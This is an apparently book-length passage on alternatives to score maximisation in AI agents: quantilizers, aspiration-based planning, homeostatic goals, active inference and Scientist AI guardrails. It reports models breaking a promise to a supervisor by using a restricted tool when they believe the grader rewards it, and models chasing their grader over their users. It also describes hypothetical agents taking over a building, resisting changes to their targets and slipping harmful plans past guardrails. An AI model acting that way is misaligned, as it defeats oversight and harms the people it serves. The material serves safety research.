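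When options tie at the edge of the kept fraction, Taylor's original definition breaks the tie arbitrarily, which can give all the remaining probability to the worse of two equally ranked options. Turner instead divides that probability among the tied options in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

### The bound and what it assumes

A quantilizer comes with a guarantee. Write D(a) for the reference policy's probability of option a. The agent keeps at most D(a) of it, and then divides everything it has kept by q so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

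Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every option also has a hidden cost that is never negative, the average hidden cost can't rise by more than the same factor. Taylor proved that, among strategies that keep costs this low, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score.

In the cold store, an option's hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value. For the four options, this is 0, 0, 1 and 112. The hidden cost averages 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 112 = 1.21 under the reference policy and 12.1 with q = 0.1. The increase is exactly tenfold because all the overstatement lies in the best-scoring tenth.

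The bound doesn't depend on how high the takeover's proxy score is, which is the main advantage of quantilizing for a designer who fears that the proxy is wildly wrong somewhere. With q = 0.5, the agent takes over 2% of the time whether that score is 12 or 12 million, because only the score's rank matters. With a KL penalty or a penalty per action, a high enough score makes the takeover almost certain.

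The designer still has to choose q. If k is the average overstatement under the reference policy, the designer can pick the q that maximises the average proxy score minus k/q. With k = 1.21, this gives q = 0.5, the right answer. But a designer who overlooked the rare takeovers would estimate k at 0.09, choose q = 0.1 and get a true value of −1.9.

The bound is relative to the reference policy, so it is only as good as that policy. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, calls the chance of something extreme minuscule, but this holds only if the reference policy's own chance is much smaller than q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one: a random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected each apple. It then raises the problem of where a trustworthy heap would come from.

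Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens if the proxy can also understate the true value. Suppose waiting in the cold store has an unmeasured benefit of 2.42. The proxy is then exactly right on average over the reference policy, because this benefit cancels the overstatement elsewhere. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never waits, so it gets the overstatement without the benefit. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how far the proxy can understate the true value. If there is a limit only to how far the proxy can overstate it, either maximising the proxy or imitating the reference policy gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

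Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, and a maximiser learned to lean forwards and fall over. The quantilizers, which were networks trained to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximiser on all three tasks. With q = 0.01, they did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but somewhat worse on the other two, a car between two hills and a pinball game.

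The guarantee applied in only one task, Pinball. So it didn't predict where quantilizing would help, perhaps because the networks only approximated the policies that the theorem describes.

### Repeated choices and lost usefulness

A harmful plan can exceed the bound if the agent carries it out through many separate choices. Suppose taking over requires five steps on five different days, and the reference policy takes each step 10% of the time, so it completes the plan once in 100,000 runs. An agent that quantilizes separately each day with q = 0.1 is certain to take all five steps if they always rank highest. Each choice stays within the factor of 10, but together they make the takeover 100,000 times as likely. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's weaknesses.

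Quantilizing once over whole five-day plans would lead to the takeover in at most one run in 10,000. But with four options a day, there are about 10¹⁸ plans for a month, too many to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that avoids listing them and whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It assumes that the hidden harm is an unknown penalty added to the reward at each step. Under that assumption, quantilizing is not much harder than ordinary reward maximisation. If a harm arises only from a particular combination of steps, the state must record the earlier steps for the assumption to hold.

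The bound also limits how often a quantilizer chooses good options. If the operators find a brilliant repair one night in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most one night in 100,000. Lowering q raises this limit but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that, for quantilizers built on models that imitate human text, each halving of q doubles the number of samples the agent has to draw but adds only one bit of selection. At q = 1/1,000, the agent needs about a thousand samples for ten bits. The post concludes that a developer would probably gain more ability by training a bigger model for longer. Asking the model to imitate very capable agents instead is risky because some of those agents may be deceptive.

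A quantilizer's probabilities also maximise the expected proxy score, subject to the limit that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. In this respect, a quantilizer resembles the limits on average interventions. But an agent can approximate a quantilizer without solving that maximisation problem. For q = 0.1, it can draw 100 options from the reference policy and pick one at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores.

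### Aiming for a particular score

Satisficers and quantilizers still treat a higher score as better, or at least as no worse. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and other members of the SatisfIA project have tried to remove this assumption. They give the agent an aspiration, such as "make the expected score equal 8", so that an expected score of 12 is as wrong as one of 4.

Adjusting the thermostat meets this aspiration, but so do some mixtures of other options:

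| Policy | Expected proxy score | Variance of the score | KL divergence from the reference policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adjust | 8 | 0 | 0.9 nats | 8 |
| Rebuild 80%, wait 20% | 8 | 16 | 1.6 nats | 7.2 |
| Take over 2/3, wait 1/3 | 8 | 32 | 2.7 nats | −66.7 |

An aspiration reverses one incentive of maximisation, because an absurdly high proxy score makes an option less likely to be chosen. If an agent aims for an average score of 8 and no option scores below zero, it can choose an 800-point option at most 1% of the time. For a 12-point option, the limit is two thirds of the time, which offers little protection.

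In a more alarming example from Heitzig's team, an agent meant to restore the world's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could make the expected temperature exactly right by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

### Passing the aspiration from step to step

To avoid such extremes, the team's planning algorithm lets the agent choose moderate actions at each step and carries the aspiration forward. Suppose the cold store's agent should score 16 over two days and can choose any of the four options each day. If it rebuilds the controller on the first day, there is a 25% chance that the new one is faulty and limits the second day's score to 4.

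Before acting, the agent works backwards from the last day to find the lowest and highest expected totals that can follow each choice. It then gives each choice its own target, as close to 16 as that range allows:

| First day | Lowest total | Highest total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Adjust | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Rebuild | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Take over | 12 | 24 | 16 |

Next, the agent selects one choice whose target is at most 16 and another whose target is at least 16, then picks between them with the probability that makes the average target 16. The designer can decide how the agent selects this pair.

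Suppose the agent rebuilds. The target of 16 lies 60% of the way from 10 to 20, so the agent also aims 60% of the way up the next day's range. This gives a target of 7.2 if the controller works and 2.4 if it doesn't. The average is 0.75 × 7.2 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 6, and adding the first day's 10 gives 16. The agent therefore still meets the aspiration on average, even though it aims lower when less is possible.

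Because every step preserves the expected total in this way, one can prove by working backwards that the agent fulfils its aspiration. The proof requires a correct model of the world, a task that ends after finitely many steps, and a target within the range that is possible at the start. It guarantees only the average total, so an agent that should buy one apple over two days might toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy one, and half the time it would come home with none or two.

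*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a convex set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit in any combination for at most €1 each. Nobody has to combine the quantities into a single score, because the set defines which trade-offs are acceptable.

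Finding everything that is achievable in several dimensions is expensive, so the agent tracks only a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. For two quantities, their expected totals form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing them. At each step it then

1. picks one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each corner,
2. shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits what each candidate can achieve,
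3. finds probabilities for the candidates that bring the average back inside the original set, with as much weight as possible on the free choice, and
4. draws an action and carries its set forward to the next state.

Once the agent has its reference policies, the amount of calculation at each step grows only polynomially with the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but their experiments on random environments suggest that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of quantities.

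### Choosing among the ways to meet an aspiration

Safety has to come from how the agent makes the free choice. In the cold store, suppose the agent picks its pair at random, with equal chances for wait and adjust on the low side and for adjust, rebuild and take over on the high side. It then chooses to take over 11% of the time. If it instead weights each candidate by exp(−0.5 × number of actions), it chooses to take over about once in 37,000 choices. The aspiration is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the added criterion, which has the usual weaknesses of counting actions.

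Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria that don't refer to the task. The agent could prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low or that stay close to a default policy, both of which favour adjusting the thermostat. They also define a "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent *could* make the future if it tried. For example, an agent with one choice left among four guaranteed outcomes has a disordering potential of log 4, or 1.4 nats. An action that gave it a choice among 1,000 such outcomes would raise this to 6.9 nats, so an agent that avoids high disordering potential has a reason not to acquire that control.

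They advise against minimising any of these criteria, because that would give the agent a new objective to push to an extreme. They recommend making low values more likely while leaving some randomness in the choice of action.

Simple criteria can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. In one of the team's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. When the agent looked only one step ahead, a criterion meant to keep its targets away from the extremes made it harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. A similar criterion for the size of each day's harvest, also applied one step ahead, made it harvest nothing for four days, so it needed the maximum on both of the last two.

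### The attempt to learn aspirations

Before turning to planning, the group tried to train agents to meet aspirations. An intern supervised by Heitzig adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent learns to estimate the expected return after each action. The adapted agent aimed at a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, instead of always taking the action with the highest estimate.

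This worked on bandits, which are problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with random payouts and its choices don't affect later ones. The return rose linearly with λ in bandits. In other problems it didn't, so a designer could not choose a particular return by setting λ. In one small example, the expected return was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gave 5 rather than the 10 that a linear relationship would give.

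The intern then had the agent carry a target return forward, much as the later planner does. This again worked on bandits but was unreliable in a boat race and a simple grid. A maximiser can act well with inaccurate estimates as long as they rank the best action first, but an agent that aims for a particular return needs accurate estimates. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent treated its target as hard to reach and chose the highest-scoring actions. Later it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each run.

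This failure matters to designers because the agent behaved like a maximiser when it knew least. The more stable versions subtracted the reward already received from the target, but this loses the guarantee because a lucky step can leave a remaining target that no action can meet.

Heitzig concluded that these problems came more from the learning algorithms than from the idea of aspirations, and moved to planning with a known model. The team also began to require a hand-written decision rule, so that its properties are known in advance. The agent can use learning to improve its model of the world, but not to produce the rule that picks its actions. This excludes agents that consist of one large trained network, as most agents now do. However, Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which learning the reference policies worked for a single quantity.

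### Tests on current models

Developers of language models already use a method closely related to quantilizing. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N candidate answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Since the system can only return an answer it has sampled, no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so N corresponds to 1/q in quantilizing.

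*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as N, the number of options sampled, grows. The same happens in the cold store if the agent draws N options from the reference policy. The average true value rises from 3.0 with one draw to 4.0 with three, then falls to −1.8 with ten. With 75 draws, the agent takes over in 53% of cases.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a remedy on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The system drew one of 75 candidate actions at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The authors call the improvement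 modest. This method still gives extra weight to a candidate with a wildly inflated score, whereas a quantilizer would use only its rank.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models as they generate text. Its method, SITAlign, maximises a primary objective while requiring secondary objectives to reach set thresholds, so it is still maximising under constraints. If the primary objective is flawed, the thresholds help only where they happen to exclude outputs that exploit the flaw.

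None of these tests runs a true quantilizer or an aspiration-based planner on a language-model agent, possibly in part because there is no standard way to train one. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey's method of imitating the best demonstrations is one answer, but it requires many demonstrations, and a network trained on only a few may behave differently in new situations.

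Google DeepMind doesn't expect the approach to be worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that making an agent optimise less restricts its planning everywhere, including where the reward is sound, and so greatly reduces performance. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning, as MONA does. This view is reasonable for today's products, but weaker for tasks in which one bad action would do more harm than all the lost performance.

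### Requirements for a non-maximising rule

A rule that doesn't seek the highest score needs a stopping condition, and the designer has to check that harmless behaviour can meet it. Past records can help with this check. The cold store's reference policy scores at least 8 half the time but reaches 12 only 1% of the time, so ordinary behaviour can often meet a target of 8 but rarely one of 12. The designer also has to specify what the agent should do when no action meets the condition, such as asking for help, because searching harder would be dangerous.

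The rule must then specify how to choose among the acceptable options. Choosing the option that minimises some other quantity makes that quantity the new objective. Drawing from the reference policy avoids this. In the cold store, it gives the same result as quantilizing with q = 0.5, and the agent adjusts 80% of the time, rebuilds 18% and takes over 2%.

Because of that 2%, the rule also needs a limit on rare extreme acts. Dima and colleagues' aspiration sets can include one directly, for instance by requiring that the chance of a tenant losing heating stay below 0.1%, but the designer has to name the event and the agent has to predict it. To avoid naming events, the agent could instead discard any option that the reference policy takes less than 5% of the time. It would then adjust 82% of the time and rebuild 18%, for an average true value of 8.2. However, the effect of this limit depends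 on how finely the options are divided. If the records listed 20 ways of rebuilding the controller, each with a probability of 0.45%, the agent would discard them all. It would also discard an emergency repair that the operators needed on one night in 200, even on the night the compressor failed.

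## Aiming at a range or a prediction instead of a high score

An aspiration sets a target for the agent's score. A designer can instead set targets for quantities in the world, ask the agent to make its observations match its expectations, or train a system that only predicts. None of these aims requires a quantity to grow without limit. The designer needs to know what the agent does after meeting each aim, and whether it meets the aim by searching for a maximum.

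### Keeping variables near their set points

Animals keep their body temperature, blood sugar and water content within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this process into a reward. They describe the animal's internal state as a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal value, or set point, h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The "drive" D measures how far the animal is from its set points:

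D = (the sum, over all i, of |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With m = n = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which reproduces several facts about animals, such as that food is worth more to a hungrier one. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Food is therefore rewarding only up to a point. A meal that takes the animal far enough past its set point has a negative reward.

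Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as minimising deviation from the set points. Suppose the drive starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and ends at zero. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, so collecting terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation. D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the most reward has the least total discounted deviation.

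For example, suppose γ is 0.9. If the drive goes from 4 to 2 to 0, the deviation is 2 and the reward is 3.8. If it goes from 4 to 6 to 2 to 0, the deviation is 7.8 and the reward is 3.22. Without discounting, both paths give a reward of 4, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the detour, even if a drive of 6 were dangerous.

The agent is therefore still maximising a reward. This reward depends only on the latest step, provided the state includes the internal variables, so it passes the rewriting test. Unlike with an ordinary reward, the agent can never earn more than D₀ in total. Its losses have no such limit, which affects what it does once it is comfortable.

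Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days, the animals' temperature dropped less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent likewise learned to start warming itself at the cue, because this kept its total deviation from the set point smallest. An agent of this kind stays inactive at its set point only if it expects nothing to push it away.

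### The case for several bounded objectives

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI agents should have many goals of this type. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggests the reward

−(the sum, over all i, of wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²)

where wᵢ is the importance of goal i. Part of the argument is that this describes many human needs more accurately than an unlimited goal does. Too much food is bad for the eater's nutrition, and not just for other goals that the eater neglects.

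The squared penalty also affects how the agent trades one goal off against another. It makes the reward concave, so each further unit of progress towards a target is worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of both food and water and can collect 10 units in total. If it collects only food, the penalty is 0² + 10² = 100. If it collects 5 of each, the penalty is 5² + 5² = 50. If the penalty were proportional to the shortfall, it would be 10 either way, and the agent could ignore water without any extra penalty. Pihlakas also recommends concave functions for goals with no natural upper limit, such as saving money, so that the agent doesn't put all its effort into one goal.

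Pihlakas expects an agent that has met all its targets to be "content to remain idle", and to have little reason to prevent people from changing the targets. The claim about changing targets depends on designing the agent to expect such changes. An agent that judges the future by its present targets loses points when someone changes them, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

The cold store's proxy, a steady temperature, is already a homeostatic goal, but maximising it leads to a takeover. Adding the tenants' room temperatures to the agent's goals would prevent this, because a takeover that cooled their rooms from 20°C to 10°C would produce a squared deviation of 100 per room. But this works only because the designer thought of the tenants. Pihlakas suggests including low impact as one of the goals, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

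### Endless effort towards a bounded aim

An agent whose goal has an upper limit may still do an unlimited amount of work to secure it. An agent that loses points for each day the warehouse is out of range takes over the building. So does an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a threshold, because taking over succeeds slightly more often than rebuilding. Pihlakas acknowledges that a goal bounded at each moment can be unbounded over time, because the need keeps returning.

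A goal that the agent has to meet only once has a similar problem. In the discussion below Pihlakas's post, a commenter imagines an agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The agent can never be quite certain that they are there and will stay there, so it can always do more to raise the probability, for example from 99.99% to 99.9999%. If success is worth 1 point, this improvement adds 0.000099 points to the expected score. A penalty that deducts 0.001 points for the extra work would make the agent stop, but without one it would continue despite the limit on the number of paperclips. The commenter adds that even an agent penalised for effort could delegate the job to a tireless helper.

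Pihlakas replied that an agent with many goals would find it wasteful to keep fortifying the bin, and would have to account for any damage its helper did to the other goals. This is a good answer when the goals compete for the same resources, but a weaker one when they don't, since the agent can attend to its other needs while the helper keeps fortifying the bin. Pihlakas also warns that a safety goal can go wrong in the same way if an agent spends all its resources checking that it has done no harm, and therefore wants diminishing returns for safety checks too.

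### Language models on homeostatic tasks

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to bounded aims over many steps. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text simulations. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current readings, the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

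| Task | What the model should do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | Keep it near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two variables | Keep both near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Two stockpiles | Divide up to 10 units per step evenly | Both models tended to favour one stockpile |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting it | Claude took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |

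In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini managed two variables sensibly for seven steps and then began adding too much to the second. From step 31 it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, to 325 at step 99. The variable ended 10,978 above its target of 100. The scoring gave 1 point for each unit consumed and deducted 10 points for each unit of deviation once the variable was more than 10 away from its target. By the end, the model was gaining about 300 points from a typical addition and losing more than 100,000 in penalties.

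The stockpile task rewarded each addition less as the pile grew and penalised imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first pile. Under the task's formula, its harvest over the whole run was worth about 254 points, compared with 337 for ending with equal piles. By the last step, the penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points per step. An explicit hint that balance increases reward improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

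The models could also do too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the resource was at its maximum, although the regrowth formula would have let it take 5 at every step indefinitely.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose rightly describe the failures as resembling runaway optimisers, but an agent searching for the highest score would have stopped, since stopping scored far better. The regular increases of 5 look more like a model continuing a number sequence it had started itself. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer this as one explanation, alongside a default tendency to maximise and training that adds up rewards linearly. They note that their evidence concerns behaviour, not mechanism.

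The tests have other limits. The models only read the scores in a prompt and were not trained on this objective. The prompt told them to "optimise for the best rewards", and they earned points for consumption, so the objective wasn't purely homeostatic. The paper gives examples of failures but no overall failure rates, and developers have since released much more capable models. Still, both models could do nothing when they had one variable to manage, but failed to do so with two. A designer who tests restraint on a single objective for ten or twenty steps could easily miss this failure.

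### Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an organism has a model of what causes its observations, and it perceives and acts to keep surprise low. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the observation's probability under the model. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive is the same quantity, because one can choose a model in which states far from the set points are improbable.

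Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses an upper bound on it, the variational free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula

F = KL(q(s); p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

where s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is what the organism currently believes about it, and p(s|o) is what it should believe after observing o. KL divergence is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. Improving the belief q lowers F towards that limit, which is the theory's account of perception.

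An agent that is choosing a plan hasn't yet made the observations that will follow, so it uses a forecast. The expected free energy of a plan is

G = KL(forecast observations; preferred observations) + ambiguity

The preferred observations are a probability distribution over what the agent expects to observe if things go as they should. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be, on average, even if the agent knew the true state. The agent favours plans with a low G.

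Suppose the agent in the cold store observes only whether the warehouse is in the right range, and its sensor is perfect, so the ambiguity is zero. The value of G for each plan then depends heavily on how often the agent prefers to find the warehouse in range:

| Plan | Chance of being in range | G if the agent prefers 95% | G if the agent prefers 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the thermostat | 95% | 0 | 0.148 |
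| Rebuild the controller | 98% | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Take over the building | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0 |

With a preference of 95%, the agent adjusts the thermostat, because keeping the store in range nearly all the time would depart from that preference. At 99.9%, it takes over the building instead. The 95% preference does give the agent a notion of "enough", but it has the same weakness as an aspiration, because a plan to take over the building and then deliberately let the store get warm on one day in 20 also has a G of zero.

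An active inference agent still searches for the plan with the best score, which here is the lowest expected free energy, G. As its preference for an outcome approaches certainty, it chooses the plan most likely to achieve that outcome, as an ordinary maximiser would. *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa et al., 2023) shows that when the preferences concentrate on the states with the highest reward, the standard form of active inference chooses reward-maximising actions if it plans one step ahead, but not always if it plans further. A more elaborate version, which accounts for how the agent will later update its beliefs, can find the reward-maximising actions for any finite number of steps.

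An active inference agent doesn't necessarily rest after meeting its preferences either. One can rewrite G as

G = −(average of ln P(o)) − (expected information gain)

where P(o) is the preferred probability of observation o, and the information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. If two plans satisfy the preferences equally well, the agent picks the one that teaches it more. In the cold store, that might mean opening the other tenants' control cabinets to see how they work.

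### The dark-room objection

If organisms try to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that this would be a biological dead end, so perception and action must be about more than reducing surprise. The dark room is a version of the inaction trap, because an agent penalised only for surprise may do best by making sure that nothing happens.

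Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model, and a human's model doesn't predict a life in a dark room. In the formal version given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an agent minimises its long-run surprise given its own model, H[S|m], rather than the unpredictability of its surroundings, H[S]. Evolution has built in some of the model's expectations, such as having enough water.

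Suppose someone's model assigns a probability of about 1 in 20 to each of several kinds of ordinary day and 1 in 1,000 to a day in a dark room. An ordinary day then has a surprise of about 3.0 nats, and a day in the dark room has 6.9, even though nothing unpredictable happens there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about expected free energy, and notes that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

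The reply answers the objection, but it makes everything important depend on the model's expectations. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose these expectations, which then guide its behaviour as a reward otherwise would. If the theory does not restrict which expectations are allowed, one can also explain any behaviour by saying that the organism expected to behave that way, much as one can describe a bottle cap as maximising something.

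Giving an agent a bat's expectation of darkness and silence wouldn't guarantee restraint. The agent would have a reason to stay where it is, but also a reason to lock the door, because a visitor with a torch would be very surprising.

### A system that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing preferences altogether. Its "Scientist AI" combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It outputs probabilities, such as the probability that an event will happen or that an explanation is true. Current language models learn to imitate what people write, including their deceptions, whereas this system would learn to explain why people wrote it.

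The case that such training creates no goal rests on a property of the score that predictors usually learn from, the log-likelihood. If an event has a true probability p and the system predicts q, its expected score is

p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the best prediction is q = p. The system can't improve its score by shifting its prediction towards an outcome that somebody would like. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that their training objective has a single optimal solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and that more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

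The argument requires that the system's answers don't affect the events it predicts. A perfect forecaster has an average log score of −0.69 on an event with a probability of 50%, but −0.06 on one with a probability of 99%. If the system could influence events and its training rewarded the resulting accuracy, it would gain by making the world more predictable. It would then have the same incentive as the agent in the dark room, but with much more power over its surroundings.

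Bengio and colleagues keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. A forecast of an election could change how people vote, so they also suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. As a further safeguard, a second copy of the system could withhold an answer if releasing it would influence the world in an unethical way.

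If all this works, the system has nothing left to pursue once it has answered a question. Training still searches for a maximum, but it maximises accuracy on fixed data. The remaining worry is that the single optimal solution determines the right answers but not how a network computes them, and that a network with finite training won't reach that solution exactly. Two networks could give the same answers on all the training data and different answers later, and one of them might run a search of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared for learned systems in general.

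Bengio and colleagues expect the prior, the weight each theory has before the system sees any data, to favour honest theories over those with hidden agendas. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitators is a reason for caution, because a theory with a hidden agenda may need only a little more code than an honest one.

### Using predictions to choose actions

A predictor without preferences can still be part of a system that has them. Suppose the owners of the cold store ask the predictor how likely each option is to keep the warehouse in range, and a short program carries out whichever option has the highest probability. If that option is taking over the building, the program does it. The predictor and the program together act as a maximiser, even though the predictor gives its true estimates and has no preference about the result.

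Asking for advice in a different form doesn't necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues want their system to understand dangerous agents well enough to predict them, so someone could ask it what a ruthless and very capable manager would do with the cold store, and then do it. The predictor's lack of goals would offer no protection against that.

Among other uses, Bengio and colleagues recommend the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Another AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit that people have set. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance that a tenant loses heating, and the Scientist AI estimates that chance at 0.2% for rebuilding the controller and 90% for taking over. The guardrail blocks the takeover, so an agent that maximises the proxy score rebuilds the controller, which is the best option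 for the owners.

A guardrail has a clear advantage over an impact penalty, because a very high proxy score can't outweigh a harm. But people still have to say which harms count, and the agent still searches for the highest score among the actions that pass. That search favours harmful plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A guardrail is therefore safer if the agent can submit only a few plans and people investigate each blocked plan.

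Critics of non-agentic AI also doubt that it would stay non-agentic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), published well before the Scientist AI proposal, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems which act are more useful than systems which only advise, because nobody has to wait for a person to approve each step. Systems which act can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Competition would then push developers to turn their predictors into agents.

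Bengio and colleagues answer part of this in advance by arguing that a system can design good scientific experiments from probabilistic predictions alone, without reinforcement learning, so science would not need agents to choose its data. However, picking the most informative experiment still means maximising something, and the most informative experiment on a building's power supply might be to switch it off. The proposal is safer than an agent here mainly if a person decides whether to run the experiment, and Branwen expects competition to remove the delay this causes. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build powerful agents despite the risks, and offer the guardrail partly for that case.

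## Checking whether restraint survives training and self-modification

A training signal determines only which behaviour gets reinforced, so the designer has to check separately what the trained agent pursues. Even an agent that has learned a restrained rule may abandon it if it can rewrite itself or build other agents.

### What training reinforces

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for coins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a model can behave correctly for the wrong reason. The same can happen with restraint. An agent that never touches the other tenants' equipment during training may have learned only that the useful buttons are on the left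 of the screen, rather than to leave the equipment alone.

Turner made the general point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which corrected the common assumption that any agent trained on reward must end up wanting it. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever calculations came before it, and that an agent can go through its whole training without representing the reward, let alone wanting it. That logic still holds, and Højmark and colleagues accept it, but they also found that some models come to track what earns reward and that this tendency grows as training goes on.

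A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

### Evidence that models follow their grader

To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs about those preferences by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader.

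The documents have to say that the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that European law required a particular coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. Without a stated conflict, a model that wants to please users could likewise assume that they share the grader's preferences.

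The team applied the test to successive saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's style tended to grow during training. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test bears directly on restraint. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

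| Saved version | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was the more restrained of the two. In fact, its restraint depended much more on what it believed would score well. (Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate from where it had started, perhaps by making honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the columns means more than either figure alone.)

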